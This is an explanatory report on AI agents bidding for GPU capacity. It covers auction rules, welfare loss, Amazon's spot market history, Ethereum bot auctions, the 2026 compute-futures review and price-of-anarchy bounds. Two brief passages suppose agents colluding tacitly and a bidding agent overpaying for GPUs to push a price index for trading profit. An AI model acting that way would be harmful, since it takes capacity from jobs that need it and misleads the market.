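# AI agents bidding for computing capacity: strategic behaviour, welfare loss and allocation rules

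## What it means for a software agent to bid for computing capacity

A compute market is any arrangement in which bids or prices determine who may use processors, and when. The processors discussed here are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which are used to train and run AI models. Companies have rented out processors by the hour for years. For most of that time a person decided what to rent and what to pay, but software can now make those decisions. A bidding agent is a program that chooses bids or requests by itself for an owner, who may be a single user, a team inside a firm or a whole firm. When there are too few processors for every job, the allocation rule determines which jobs wait or go without.

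### What sellers offer

The common unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU for one hour. A GPU that runs for a month supplies about 730 GPU-hours. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), that is also the contract size of the compute futures that the exchange operator CME Group and the firm Silicon Data announced in May 2026. The reported price depends on the measure used. For Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour and a transaction index of $2.74. At $2.74 an hour, a month of one H100 costs about $2,000. GPU-hours are also a crude measure of use. *Agora* (2025), a proposal for pricing GPUs by consumption, found that jobs charged the same hourly rate on the same hardware differed by a factor of up to 45 in their use of a single resource.

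Buyers can also reserve blocks of up to 64 machines, placed close together on a fast network, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. They can book a block up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel or split it (AWS, *Capacity Blocks for ML*). The largest block holds 512 GPUs (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024). AWS also rents out spare machines at a steep discount and takes them back on two minutes' notice when it needs them (AWS, *Spot Instances*).

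OpenAI lets a customer buy priority for a single request by marking it as "fast" and paying a premium over the standard rate, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026) lists the March 2026 prices for a million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) on GPT 5.4 as $5.00 with priority, $2.50 at the standard tier and $1.25 at a less reliable tier. At all three tiers, the customer buys a model's response and the seller finds the chips to produce it.

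Computing capacity is awkward to sell, mainly because nobody can store it. Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, compare it to electricity, because an hour that nobody uses is lost. *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (2025) treats cloud capacity as a good with an infinite storage cost, so the seller can make buyers wait but cannot save unused capacity for later.

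Large jobs add a second difficulty. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) report in *Quota Marketplace* that a request for 64 chips at Google often needs a four-by-four-by-four cube spread over 16 connected machines. Sixty-four free chips scattered around the fleet would not meet that request. Economists call such units complements because they are worth more together than apart. Hours can be complements too. Zang and Andrade give each job a deadline and a minimum run length, and assume that a training run is worth nothing if it misses the deadline or runs for less than the minimum.

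Demand for AWS's spare machines and the number available can change from moment to moment. AWS may reclaim a machine because it needs the capacity or because the price has risen above the buyer's stated maximum, and AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* warns that buyers who state a maximum lose their machines more often. An interrupted job may lose all the work it has done unless it can pause and resume elsewhere, in which case it loses only a little time.

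### Ways of deciding who gets it

The simplest rule is a posted price. AWS charges a fixed hourly rate for its ordinary machines, and a customer who asks for one when none are free gets an error message. A queue instead keeps the request open until capacity is available. Urgent jobs then wait along with trivial ones, unless the seller also charges for priority.

In a sealed-bid auction, each buyer names a price without seeing the other bids. The startup Computable opened one in July 2026 for GPU nodes (servers), sold by the week from August to January. According to Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), each bid specified a number of nodes, a choice of weeks and a price; winners would pay what they bid, and the earlier of two equal bids would win. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes an open format,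 the ascending clock auction, in which the auctioneer announces a price for each resource, collects the quantities bidders request at that price, and raises the price wherever requests exceed supply.

A two-sided exchange takes offers from hardware owners as well as buyers, so sellers may also have reason to misreport. Zang and Andrade show that a hardware owner can profit by overstating its costs under the matching rule that would produce the most welfare. Proportional sharing gives each bidder a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total money bid, instead of dividing bidders into winners and losers. A bidder that offers 3 against a rival's 1 gets three quarters of the chips. Most of these rules can also run on credits, an artificial currency that buys only computing inside one organisation or system, as Google's internal market for training chips does.

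### Bidding agents and their owners

A bidding agent can be as simple as the proxy bidders in the clock auction, which follow a fixed rule for how much to request at each price. A learning algorithm adjusts its bids based on what earlier bids won and cost, and its owner may be unable to predict its next bid. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works from instructions in ordinary language and can call other software to carry them out.

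Language-model agents can already rent GPUs. The GPU network io.net launched a service for them in March 2026 (*New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power*, press release in The Green Sheet, 2026). The tools described in the company's documentation, *Agent Cloud*, let an agent look up hardware, estimate the price, rent a cluster, extend the rental and pay the bill when credit runs short. They don't let the agent bid, so it can only accept or decline the quoted price.

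An agent's owner sets the job, the budget and the deadline. AWS made a payment service for agents generally available in August 2026 (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Customers can open a payment session with limits of, for example, $100 and one hour, and the service refuses any payment beyond either limit (AWS, *Create a payment session*). The agent chooses the seller, the timing and the amount within such limits. At Google, engineers rank their team's jobs and can cap the price of each, and an automated bidder turns the ranking into bids.

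To bid sensibly, though, an agent needs to know how much the job is worth to its owner, and a spending limit is a poor guide to that. A job with a $100 limit could be worth $20 or $2,000.

### Buying capacity and bidding to serve

Agents can bid for computing capacity itself, but a good deal of recent research concerns markets in which they bid for the right to answer a user's request with their own capacity. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such market. A user submits a prompt, and the agent that bids the most pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for the prompt is the reward it expects minus the cost it expects, so computing affects that value only as a cost. For example, if an agent expects an answer to earn 8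 cents and to take 3 cents of computing, the prompt is worth 5 cents to it.

*Diagon* (2026) is a testbed for a similar market, in which agents post tasks that they may not carry out themselves and other agents bid to do the work. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) model agents that both buy and sell. The services these agents sell depend on other services, which they buy from other agents or from data centres.

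Evidence about bidding to serve prompts also applies to GPU purchases where it concerns the auction rule. A bidder who pays its own bid when it wins has the same reason to bid low in either case. The evidence applies less well where the goods differ, because a prompt is a single item that goes to one winner, while a large training run needs many chips at once.

### Two GPUs and three agents

Suppose two GPUs are free for the next hour and three agents request them. Agent A's job needs both, and its owner would pay up to 10 for the pair and nothing for one. Agent B's job needs one GPU and is worth 6 to its owner. Agent C's job also needs one and is worth 5. An agent's value is the most its owner would pay for the GPUs its job needs.

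Welfare is the total value of the allocation to everyone, including the seller's income. If A gets both GPUs, welfare is 10. If B and C get one each, it is 11. If A and B get one each, it is 6, because A can do nothing with a single GPU. The efficient allocation is the feasible one with the highest welfare, so here B and C should get one GPU each.

Payments do not change the total. If B pays 4 and C pays 3, their owners come out 2 ahead each and the seller receives 7, which makes 11. If they pay nothing, the owners gain 6 and 5, and the sum is 11 again. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, define welfare in the same way, as the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue. (The example sets the seller's own costs at zero.)

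A seller who knew the three agents' values could assign the GPUs directly, but sellers rarely do. The same problem arises within a single company. Sivan and colleagues observe that central planners know the business goals but often don't know how urgent or movable a particular job is, while engineers know this about their own jobs but lack the wider view. A posted price does not solve the problem. At 5.50 per GPU, only B buys, and the other GPU sits idle. At 4, all three agents try to buy, and if A's request arrives first, A gets both GPUs. A price of exactly 5 could work if C bought and A did not, but both would be indifferent between buying and not buying. The seller would need to know the values to find that price.

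Suppose the seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner its own bid, which extends the first-price auction to two items. If all three agents bid their values, B and C win by 11 to 10, but their owners gain nothing because each pays exactly what the GPU is worth to them. B could have bid 5.10 and still won, since 5.10 plus C's 5 is more than 10. Likewise, C could have bid 4.10 if B had bid its value. But if both agents lower their bids this way, the bids total 9.20 and A wins. Bidding below one's value to pay less is called bid shading. Here it reduces the total value of the allocation from 11 to 10, even though each agent's bid would have been a good one if the other had bid its value.

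Those bids are not stable, because with A at 10 and C at 4.10, B would do better to bid 5.95 and win. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. In this auction, one equilibrium is for A to bid 10, B to bid 5.50 and C to bid 4.50, if the seller breaks the tie in favour of B and C. A lower bid from B or C would lose, a higher one would only cost more, and A could win only by paying more than the pair is worth to it. This equilibrium happens to be efficient.

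It also requires the agents to know one another's values, which they usually have to guess. Roughgarden and colleagues work through the case of one item and two bidders. When both draw their values from the same range, with every value equally likely, each bids half its value in equilibrium and the item still goes to the bidder who values it more. When one bidder's range extends higher, that bidder bids further below its value and sometimes loses to a rival who values the item less.

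A truthful mechanism removes the reason to shade bids, because an agent can do no better than to report its real value, whatever the others do. *How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2010) gives the example of an eBay auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever is greater. If only B and C bid for one GPU with no minimum price, and B bids its real value of 6, it pays C's bid of 5. Bidding 5.50 would save B nothing, because B's own bid does not set the price, and bidding 4 would lose B the GPU and the gain of 1. Such payments are harder to design when a bidder needs both GPUs.

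### Where value gets lost

Collusion, like strategic bidding, can give the chips to the wrong jobs. Suppose the same two GPUs are sold every hour. A takes both in the odd hours, B and C take one each in the even hours, and all three bid next to nothing. Welfare then averages 10.5 an hour instead of a possible 11. If the agents fall into this pattern without any explicit agreement, it is tacit collusion.

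Crowding can reduce welfare more than strategic bidding does, even when no agent is bidding strategically. Suppose the GPUs are free for two consecutive hours and each job could run in either hour. If B and C ran in one hour and A in the other, welfare would be 21. If all three agents request only the first hour, the second goes unused and welfare is at most 11.

Bidding mistakes are different again, because they do not serve even the agent's own owner. If C's agent wrongly values its job at 3 and bids 3, A wins by 10 to 9. A truthful mechanism does not prevent this, because an agent can report its real value only if it has a sound estimate of it. *MarketBench* (2026), an evaluation of agents that bid to carry out tasks, concludes that current agents know too little about their own "production functions", meaning what they can accomplish and at what cost. That evidence is about agents offering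 to do work, but an agent buying GPU time has to make a similar estimate. If it buys five hours for a run that needs six, it may get nothing for its money.

Low prices do not in themselves reduce welfare. If B and C get their GPUs for 1 each, the seller earns less, but the right jobs are running and welfare is still 11. In the alternating scheme, the seller's income falls from 10 an hour in the equilibrium above to almost nothing, but welfare falls by only half a unit because the buyers keep nearly all the money the seller loses. Low prices can still do harm over a longer period than this example covers, if the seller earns too little to replace its GPUs and has fewer to offer the following year.

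## Where computing has been sold by bidding, and what the bidders did

Computer users have bid for machine time since the 1960s. The longest public record comes from Amazon, whose customers bid for spare machines from 2009 to 2017. The clearest record of programs bidding against each other comes from blockchains. Auctions of GPU time are newer and small, and private contracts still cover most of the trade by value.

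### Early experiments

At Harvard in the 1960s, the people who shared a PDP-1 computer placed their own bids for hours, using credits called yen. Ivan Sutherland described the scheme in the 1968 article *A Futures Market in Computer Time*. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and users got their yen back once the time they had bought was over. A budget therefore limited how much time a user could claim at once, and more important projects had larger budgets.

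In Spawn, a system from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, programs did the bidding. *Spawn* (1992), by Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, describes how each idle workstation auctioned its next slice of time by sealed bid, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. Each program received money from its owner and could pass some of it on to smaller tasks it started on other machines. The test jobs were simulations on one office network, so they showed that programs could distribute work by bidding but gave little evidence about owners with competing interests.

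Neither scheme became normal practice. The 2005 paper *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, discussed why computing markets kept reappearing without catching on. Two of the obstacles were that users found it hard to predict what a job would need and even harder to value it.

### Bids and interruptions at Amazon

Amazon opened its spot market for spare machines in December 2009. Demand for cloud machines fluctuates (Abhishek 2012), so a seller with one fixed price will sometimes have idle machines.

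*Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2013) sets out the original rules of Amazon's spot market. A customer bid the most it would pay per hour for a machine. The machine started once the spot price was below that bid and ran until the customer stopped it or the spot price rose above the bid. Everyone running the same type of machine in the same region paid the same spot price, whatever they had bid. Amazon charged by the full hour, but the last part-hour was free if a price rise had ended the run.

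Amazon said that the price followed supply and demand, which suggested an auction. In one auction that fits this description, the highest losing bid sets the price for all the winners. Suppose five customers each want one of three spare machines, and they bid 10, 8, 7, 5 and 3 cents. The top three bidders get machines and each pays 5 cents. As in an eBay auction, customers in this simple case gain nothing by shading their bids below what a machine is worth to them.

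Amazon published its spot prices but not how it set them. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues tried to work out the method from 64 price histories covering eight types of ordinary server, four regions and two operating systems. Their main analysis used prices from January to July 2010. For each possible bid, they calculated availability, the share of time that the spot price was at or below the bid. If the price was 5 cents or less for 80% of the period, a bid of 5 cents had an availability of 0.8.

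The resulting graphs looked too regular. Availability rose in a straight line across a narrow range of prices and then, in many graphs, levelled off sharply, usually above 0.95. When the researchers divided each price by the ordinary hourly rate for the same machine, the Linux machines fell into two groups, one for Virginia and one for California, Ireland and Singapore. Customers bidding independently for different machines on three continents are unlikely to have produced the same line. It would also have been odd for so many to bid within the narrow range, since a slightly higher bid would have prevented almost all interruptions.

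The researchers concluded that Amazon was usually applying a hidden reserve price, a minimum that it did not announce, and moving it at random. They found that a simple rule reproduced the price changes:

next change = −0.7 × last change + random amount

After a rise of 1 cent, for example, the rule predicts a fall of 0.7 cents, plus or minus a random amount whose typical size is 39% of the width of the price range. If the new price would be outside the range, the rule draws another random amount.

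Two further checks supported this explanation. Use of three IBM clouds followed a weekly cycle, as one would expect of real demand, but none of the eight Amazon price histories the team tested had one. The team also simulated auctions using job records from those clouds and from a scientific computing grid. A randomly moving reserve price produced the straight line under all three models of customer bidding, and a constant reserve price did not. The simulations with a constant reserve price did resemble Amazon's prices from the market's first few weeks, when bids may have set the price.

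Prices were above the narrow range only 2% of the time on average. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues therefore estimated that for the other 98% of the time the reserve price, and hardly ever a customer's bid, determined what everyone paid. They inferred this from prices because Amazon did not disclose its method, but the separate pieces of evidence agree. The price history is therefore weak evidence of what customers were bidding, although other researchers had used it for that purpose.

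Reserve prices are normal, and the random movement stopped spot machines from undercutting the ordinary ones too far. It also kept customers from assuming that a low bid would always be enough. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda told the trade magazine DCD that the problem was Amazon's claim that supply and demand set the price, because people had based academic work and economic plans on that claim.

The narrow range suggests that Amazon usually had more spare machines than customers wanted. Bids mattered when it ran short, so the other 2% of the time is more useful for studying how agents behave when capacity is scarce.

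### How customers bid, and what Amazon changed

The first weakness was the timing of price changes. In early 2010 the price never changed within an hour of the last change, or between 90 and 120 minutes after it. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues worked out that a customer could exploit this by waiting until 31 minutes after a price change and then bidding exactly the current price. There was a 50% chance of another change 30 to 60 minutes later, and about half of those changes would be increases. An increase would end the run within its first hour, making it free. The customer therefore had about a 25% chance of getting free computing, which would last 45 minutes on average.

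The researchers calculated this gain from the timing of the prices, not from the bills of customers who had tried it. Amazon changed the timing in July 2010 and again in February 2011 in the Virginia region. After the second change, the time since the last price change was almost no help in predicting the next one, and the trick stopped working. A learning algorithm could have found the trick by trial and error without knowing the rule.

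Very high bids were a larger problem. Steve Fox, the head of AutoScalr, which resold Amazon's capacity, described the reasoning to DCD. A customer that bid far above the ordinary price would keep its machines while others lost theirs. It would pay the high price for only a few minutes, until enough rivals had left, then go back to paying the low one. This worked as long as few people did it, but others copied the tactic, and Fox recalled prices of around 1,000 times the usual level.

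One customer on Amazon's spot market had placed a number of bids at $999.99 for one type of machine to avoid interruption. When a jump in demand for that type used up the spare capacity, the spot price rose to $999.99, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market*. An Amazon employee advised customers to prepare for interruptions instead of placing such bids. Amazon later capped the price at ten times the ordinary rate.

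Bids far above a job's value also made the allocation worse. Suppose one customer's job is worth $2 an hour and another's is worth $20, and both bid $1,000. If one machine is left, Amazon cannot tell from the bids which job should get it. These bidders overstated their values, the reverse of bid shading. They had reason to, since an interruption could destroy hours of work and a high bid was the only protection Amazon offered.

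Other customers left the bidding to software. Computer scientists derived strategies that weighed a lower price against time lost to interruptions and set different bids for different kinds of job. When they ran the strategies on Amazon's machines, costs were 90% lower than at the ordinary hourly price, and jobs took somewhat longer. Because the comparison is with the ordinary price, much of that saving would have come from the spot discount rather than the bidding strategies.

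Rich Wolski, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wanted predictability more than the lowest price. His team was building a cloud for several universities to share, and planned to rent spot machines when the cloud's own machines were full. Because universities work with fixed budgets, the team wrote a program that predicted how much to bid to have a 99% chance of computing for a day without interruption. Wolski told DCD that the program worked well for a couple of years.

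In November 2017 Amazon changed its pricing to make the spot price move more smoothly. *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing* (Wolski, Krintz and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect and, according to DCD, found average price increases of between 37% and 61%. Wolski was more concerned about the interruptions, which the program could not predict because they no longer followed from the published price. He described the new system as "dynamically changing retail pricing", with Amazon in full control. The change ended the universities' plan to overflow into the spot market.

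Fox noticed the same thing from the reseller's side. Prices that used to change within minutes now took days or weeks to change. When too many customers wanted a type of machine, the price stayed the same and Amazon took some machines back. Fox did not know how Amazon chose which ones. AutoScalr stopped trying to predict interruptions and spread its customers' work over more types of machine. Fox still thought the machines were a good deal.

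The change stopped customers from bidding ever higher against each other, but it also stopped them from using a bid to show that a job was urgent. A customer whose job is worth $20 can no longer outbid one whose job is worth $2 for the last machine. Whether welfare fell depends on how badly the old bids reflected the jobs' values, and nobody outside Amazon has the data to measure that.

### Bots bidding against bots on blockchains

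Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep synchronized, and it also runs small programs. It adds transactions in batches called blocks, each with room for a limited amount of computation, measured in units of gas. Until August 2021, users offered a price per unit of gas with each transaction, and the miners who assembled the blocks generally took the highest offers first. Winners paid what they had offered, so this was close to a first-price auction for computation on a shared system, with a new round roughly every 13 seconds.

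Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues studied the bots in this auction in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). Many looked for a token that was briefly trading at different prices on two of Ethereum's automated exchanges. A bot could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one within a single transaction, but only the first to do so made the profit. Several bots would send competing transactions, see each other's bids while the transactions waited for the next block, and raise their own. Daian and colleagues named these contests priority gas auctions.

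Offers could climb fast because Ethereum's most widely used software accepted a replacement only if it raised the price by at least 10%. At that rate, fifty raises in a row would multiply the first offer by about 117. Losing bots usually paid too, because their transactions still went into the block. A losing transaction failed there because the price difference had gone, and the bot paid for the gas used up to that point.

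The bidding among bots did very little for welfare. Any of them would have closed the price difference, so it hardly mattered to anyone else which one won. The fees moved money from bots to miners without changing the total. But the failed transactions took up block space that other users wanted.

Ethereum changed its fee rule in August 2021. The protocol now sets a base fee per unit of gas, which every transaction in the block must pay. If a block uses an amount of gas g and the target is T, then

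new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (g − T) / 8T)

A block can hold at most twice the target. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and six full blocks in a row double it. Users can add a tip for whoever produces the block, but the protocol destroys the base fee. If producers kept it, they could secretly refund part of it to favoured users, who would then pay less than the posted price.

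Roughgarden analysed the proposal before it took effect, in the 2020 report *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*. When the base fee is high enough that everyone willing to pay it fits into the block, a user does best to take part if the transaction is worth more than the fee, and to add a small tip. When demand jumps faster than the base fee can rise, users compete through their tips, which brings back the first-price auction until the fee catches up. Roughgarden also warned that the reform was unlikely to make Ethereum much cheaper on average, since high fees came from high demand for limited room.

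The results were close to this forecast. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that users within the same block paid more similar prices than before and waited less. The overall level of fees changed little.

Bots kept racing each other after the reform, because a bot chasing a price difference needs its transaction placed ahead of its rivals', not just included in the block. Much of that competition moved to private auctions, such as those of the firm Flashbots, in which bots send sealed bids to the companies that assemble blocks. Losing bids in these auctions normally stay off the blockchain and use none of its capacity.

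On newer, cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, bots often cannot see other users' waiting transactions, so they send large numbers of speculative ones, each of which checks for a profitable trade and stops if there is none. *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published by Flashbots in 2025, reports that on the leading networks of one common design, such bots used more than half of all gas and paid less than 10% of the fees. By those figures, the bots paid less than a ninth as much per unit of gas as everyone else. Flashbots develops auctions as a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in the finding.

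Block space differs from GPU time in ways that make these contests more intense. The bots all pursue the same profit, which is worth about the same to each of them and disappears once one of them takes it. A training job has its own value to its owner, and it usually keeps most of it if it starts an hour late. A transaction can use any gas in a block, whereas a large training run needs many connected chips for days or weeks. The escalating offers are therefore a poor guide to how agents would bid for a month of GPUs. The speculative transactions are more relevant, because any seller that charges little or nothing for an unsuccessful request gives agents a reason to send many of them.

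### GPU auctions and exchanges in late 2026

GPU sellers have started to use auctions again on a small scale. Computable, for example, has auctioned weeks of server time. The cloud company Rackspace says in its *History of Spot Instances* that it revived the open auction for spare machines in 2024, with the transparency that Amazon's auction had lacked. Some online platforms also let buyers and owners trade GPU time for immediate use.

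In July 2025, OneChronos and Auctionomics announced a more ambitious plan, to build a market for GPU computing. Auctionomics is an auction-design firm co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for work on auction theory. OneChronos runs a stock-trading venue that matches orders through frequent auctions. Traders there can make bids that depend on getting several stocks together, and this kind of bid would suit a GPU buyer that needs 64 linked chips or none.

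In August 2026, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described the wider market in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Its preliminary understanding was that prices form mainly in private deals between two parties, and that these deals carry most of the economic value. It gave no percentage and asked the industry what share of transactions takes place at published prices. So most GPU capacity, measured by value, is still sold by negotiated contract, and much of the rest is sold at posted prices. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share sold by auction.

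The CFTC cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the AI computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. The wide range is a sign that people know little about the prices.

### The futures that did not launch

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. CME Group (2026) announced on 11 August that its two futures contracts with Silicon Data would launch on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. One would follow Silicon Data's measure of the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other would follow its measure for the B200.

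Suppose a company expects to rent 100 H100s next March, or about 73,000 GPU-hours, and buys 100 one-month contracts at $2.80 an hour. If the March index is $3.30, the company receives 50 cents for each hour, or $36,500, which helps to cover its higher rent. If the index is $2.30, the company pays $36,500 instead. The contracts settle in cash and no GPUs change hands, so trading these futures would not decide who gets to use a processor. It could still affect that decision indirectly, by giving traders a reason to influence the rental price.

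This possibility was one of the regulator's main worries. The CFTC asked what would stop a large provider from shifting the index by changing its own posted rate, or by moving capacity on or off a platform whose sales the index counts. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Andrawes Bahou, head of the startup Compute Desk, warned the regulator that short-term rental markets are so thin that moving their prices would cost little. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, pointed out that related firms could trade with each other to give an impression of demand.

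This could be profitable. A trader with 1,000 contracts gains $73,000 if the index rises by 10 cents. If the trader can cause that rise by renting 10,000 GPU-hours at $1 above the going rate, the extra rent is $10,000, and the trader comes out well ahead even if the GPUs do nothing useful. A bidding agent with this goal would bid more than the computing is worth to the agent's owner and take chips away from jobs that need them.

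The review took longer than CME had planned for. In September the CFTC extended it, to 9 November according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

The futures did not launch when that period ended. According to 金融界, CME agreed on 4 November to a further 60 days at the regulator's request, which puts the earliest start in early 2027. CME's condition was that no other regulated exchange should list a similar contract in the meantime. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) named ICE and Architect as exchanges with rival contracts based on other price indexes. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*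 (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive had already complained about the length of the review in August, arguing that the prediction market Kalshi was offering a similar product.

### Are autonomous agents bidding for GPUs?

No public evidence so far shows language-model agents bidding against each other in GPU auctions or on exchanges. In its request, the CFTC asks about traders, brokers and providers but does not mention autonomous agents, and io.net's service for agents does not take bids. Software may be choosing some of the bids in sales like Computable's. Sellers cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose a bid, and none has published data on this.

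Automated trading may reach the futures first. 金融界 reports that Jump Trading, a firm known for algorithmic trading, has formed a team to trade computing with its own money and plans to quote prices for CME's contracts. DRW, another trading firm, plans to use three teams. It also backs Silicon Data, whose index would determine what the contracts pay.

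## First-price auctions: how much value strategic bidding loses

Computable's GPU auction charges winners what they bid, much as Ethereum did until 2021. Bidders in such auctions have a reason to bid less than an item is worth to them, which can reduce welfare. Economists have shown that the loss has a firm upper limit for a single item, and in most of the cases they have computed it is only a few per cent. When a job needs many linked chips and the seller auctions each chip separately, nearly all the value can be lost.

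### When shading costs welfare

Shading, or bidding below value, lowers the price but does not by itself reduce welfare. Suppose one GPU slot is worth 10 to one agent and 8 to another. If both bid 60% of their values, the bids are 6 and 4.80, and the slot goes to the agent who values it more. But if the first agent bids 6 and the second bids 7, the slot goes to the agent who values it at 8. Welfare is then 2 lower than it could be, because the first agent shaded by a larger proportion than the second. These bids are illustrative and not an equilibrium, since the first agent would do better to bid just over 7.

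Agents with similar prospects have no reason to do that. As shown earlier, two evenly matched bidders each bid half their value. Roughgarden and colleagues show that with n such bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value, or 90% with ten bidders. Because they all bid the same fraction of their value, the bidder with the highest value still wins.

Unequal bidders behave differently. In an example that goes back to the economist William Vickrey, a weak bidder's value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's anywhere between 0 and 2. In equilibrium a bidder with value v bids

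weak bidder: (4/3v) × (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))

strong bidder: (4/3v) × (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1)

A strong bidder with a value of 1 therefore bids 0.43, and a weak bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.46 and wins. The strong bidder bids low because its rival usually has a lower value, while the weak bidder can't count on that and bids closer to its own value. Averaged over all possible values, welfare is about 2% below its maximum because the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins.

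### The worst case for one item

Most auctions with unequal bidders have no neat formulas like these, so researchers ask instead how bad any equilibrium could be. They assume that each agent knows its own value but only the probabilities of the others' values. A strategy is then a rule that turns a value into a bid, and economists call a Nash equilibrium in such rules a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The price of anarchy is

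PoA = the lowest possible ratio of (expected welfare in equilibrium) to (expected welfare of the efficient allocation)

The minimum is taken over all numbers of agents, distributions of values and equilibria. Some papers invert the ratio, so 63% appears as 1.58.

For a first-price auction of one item, the price of anarchy is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The proof compares what agents earn in equilibrium with what they could earn by bidding a fixed fraction of their value. Roughgarden and colleagues give a simple version of the proof that yields a bound of 50%.

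Suppose an agent with value v switches from its usual bid to v/2. If it wins, it gains v/2. If it loses, it gains nothing, but the winning bid must have been at least v/2. In both cases its gain is at least v/2 minus the winning bid. Its expected gain in equilibrium must be at least this large, or it would switch. This holds for the agent with the highest value, and the other agents gain at least zero because they could bid half their values without losing money. The bidders' total gain is therefore at least half the highest value, minus the winning bid. The seller receives the winning bid, so the bidders and seller together gain at least half the highest value.

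Using a random bid in the argument improves the guarantee to 63%. The agent picks a bid t between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − t). If the highest rival bid is p, the agent wins whenever t is above p, and then gains v − t. The gain multiplied by the density is 1, so the expected gain is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The argument holds however the agents' values are related. When values are correlated, some auctions lose as much as the bound allows.

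Independent values give a better guarantee. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, proved that the price of anarchy is then exactly 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%. Earlier work had only placed it between 74.3% and 86.9%. In their worst case, one agent whose value is always 1 faces many weak ones. Each weak agent has little chance of winning, but the strong agent can't predict their highest bid. It bids at random, never above 0.46, and sometimes loses to an agent whose value is at most 0.73.

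Small changes in the agents' values can determine whether the auction is efficient. In another of Jin and Lu's examples, one agent's value is always 2 and its rival's is anywhere between 0 and 1. The stronger agent can bid 1 and win every time. If the stronger agent's value is 1 instead, no equilibrium is fully efficient, and in one of them a rival with a value of 0.75 wins 55% of the time. Jin and Lu also showed, in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022), that worst-case welfare losses are as large for the best equilibrium as for the worst.

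For GPUs, 63% is the safer figure because the values of computing jobs are unlikely to be independent. A conference deadline or a shortage at one large provider makes capacity more urgent for many buyers at once.

### Competition from close rivals

Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that markets of AI agents rarely resemble the worst case. In their market for prompts, several models can often answer about equally well, partly because developers distil their best models into cheaper ones that perform similarly.

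They express this as a competitive floor. In the simplest version, at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the expected best value. The winning bid then never falls below that level. If it did, at least one of the two would be losing a prompt that it could win at a profit by bidding slightly more. Welfare is at least as high as the winning bid, so the floor is safe, and the argument about random bids protects 63% of whatever lies above it. As a share of the highest possible welfare, the guarantee is

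α + (1 − 1/e)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e

If the best agent's value averages 10 cents and a rival's value is always at least 5 cents, α is 0.5. Welfare is then at least 5 cents plus 63% of the remaining 5 cents, or about 82% of the maximum.

A floor that never fails is unrealistic, since some prompts suit only one model. Trivedi and colleagues therefore let the floor fail with probability ε and count the number of agents, m, that reach it the rest of the time. The guarantee becomes

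(1 − 1/e) + α × max(0, 1/e − S), where S = [ε^(m−1) × (m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m)

S is a penalty for unreliable competition. If the agents reach 90% of the expected best value nine times out of ten, the guarantee is 84% with sixteen agents and 74% with four, but with two the penalty cancels the improvement and the guarantee returns to 63%. By the same formula, a floor that rests on two agents must hold about 93% of the time to improve the guarantee at all. A GPU seller with only two serious bidders would therefore get little assurance from this result unless both turned up almost every time.

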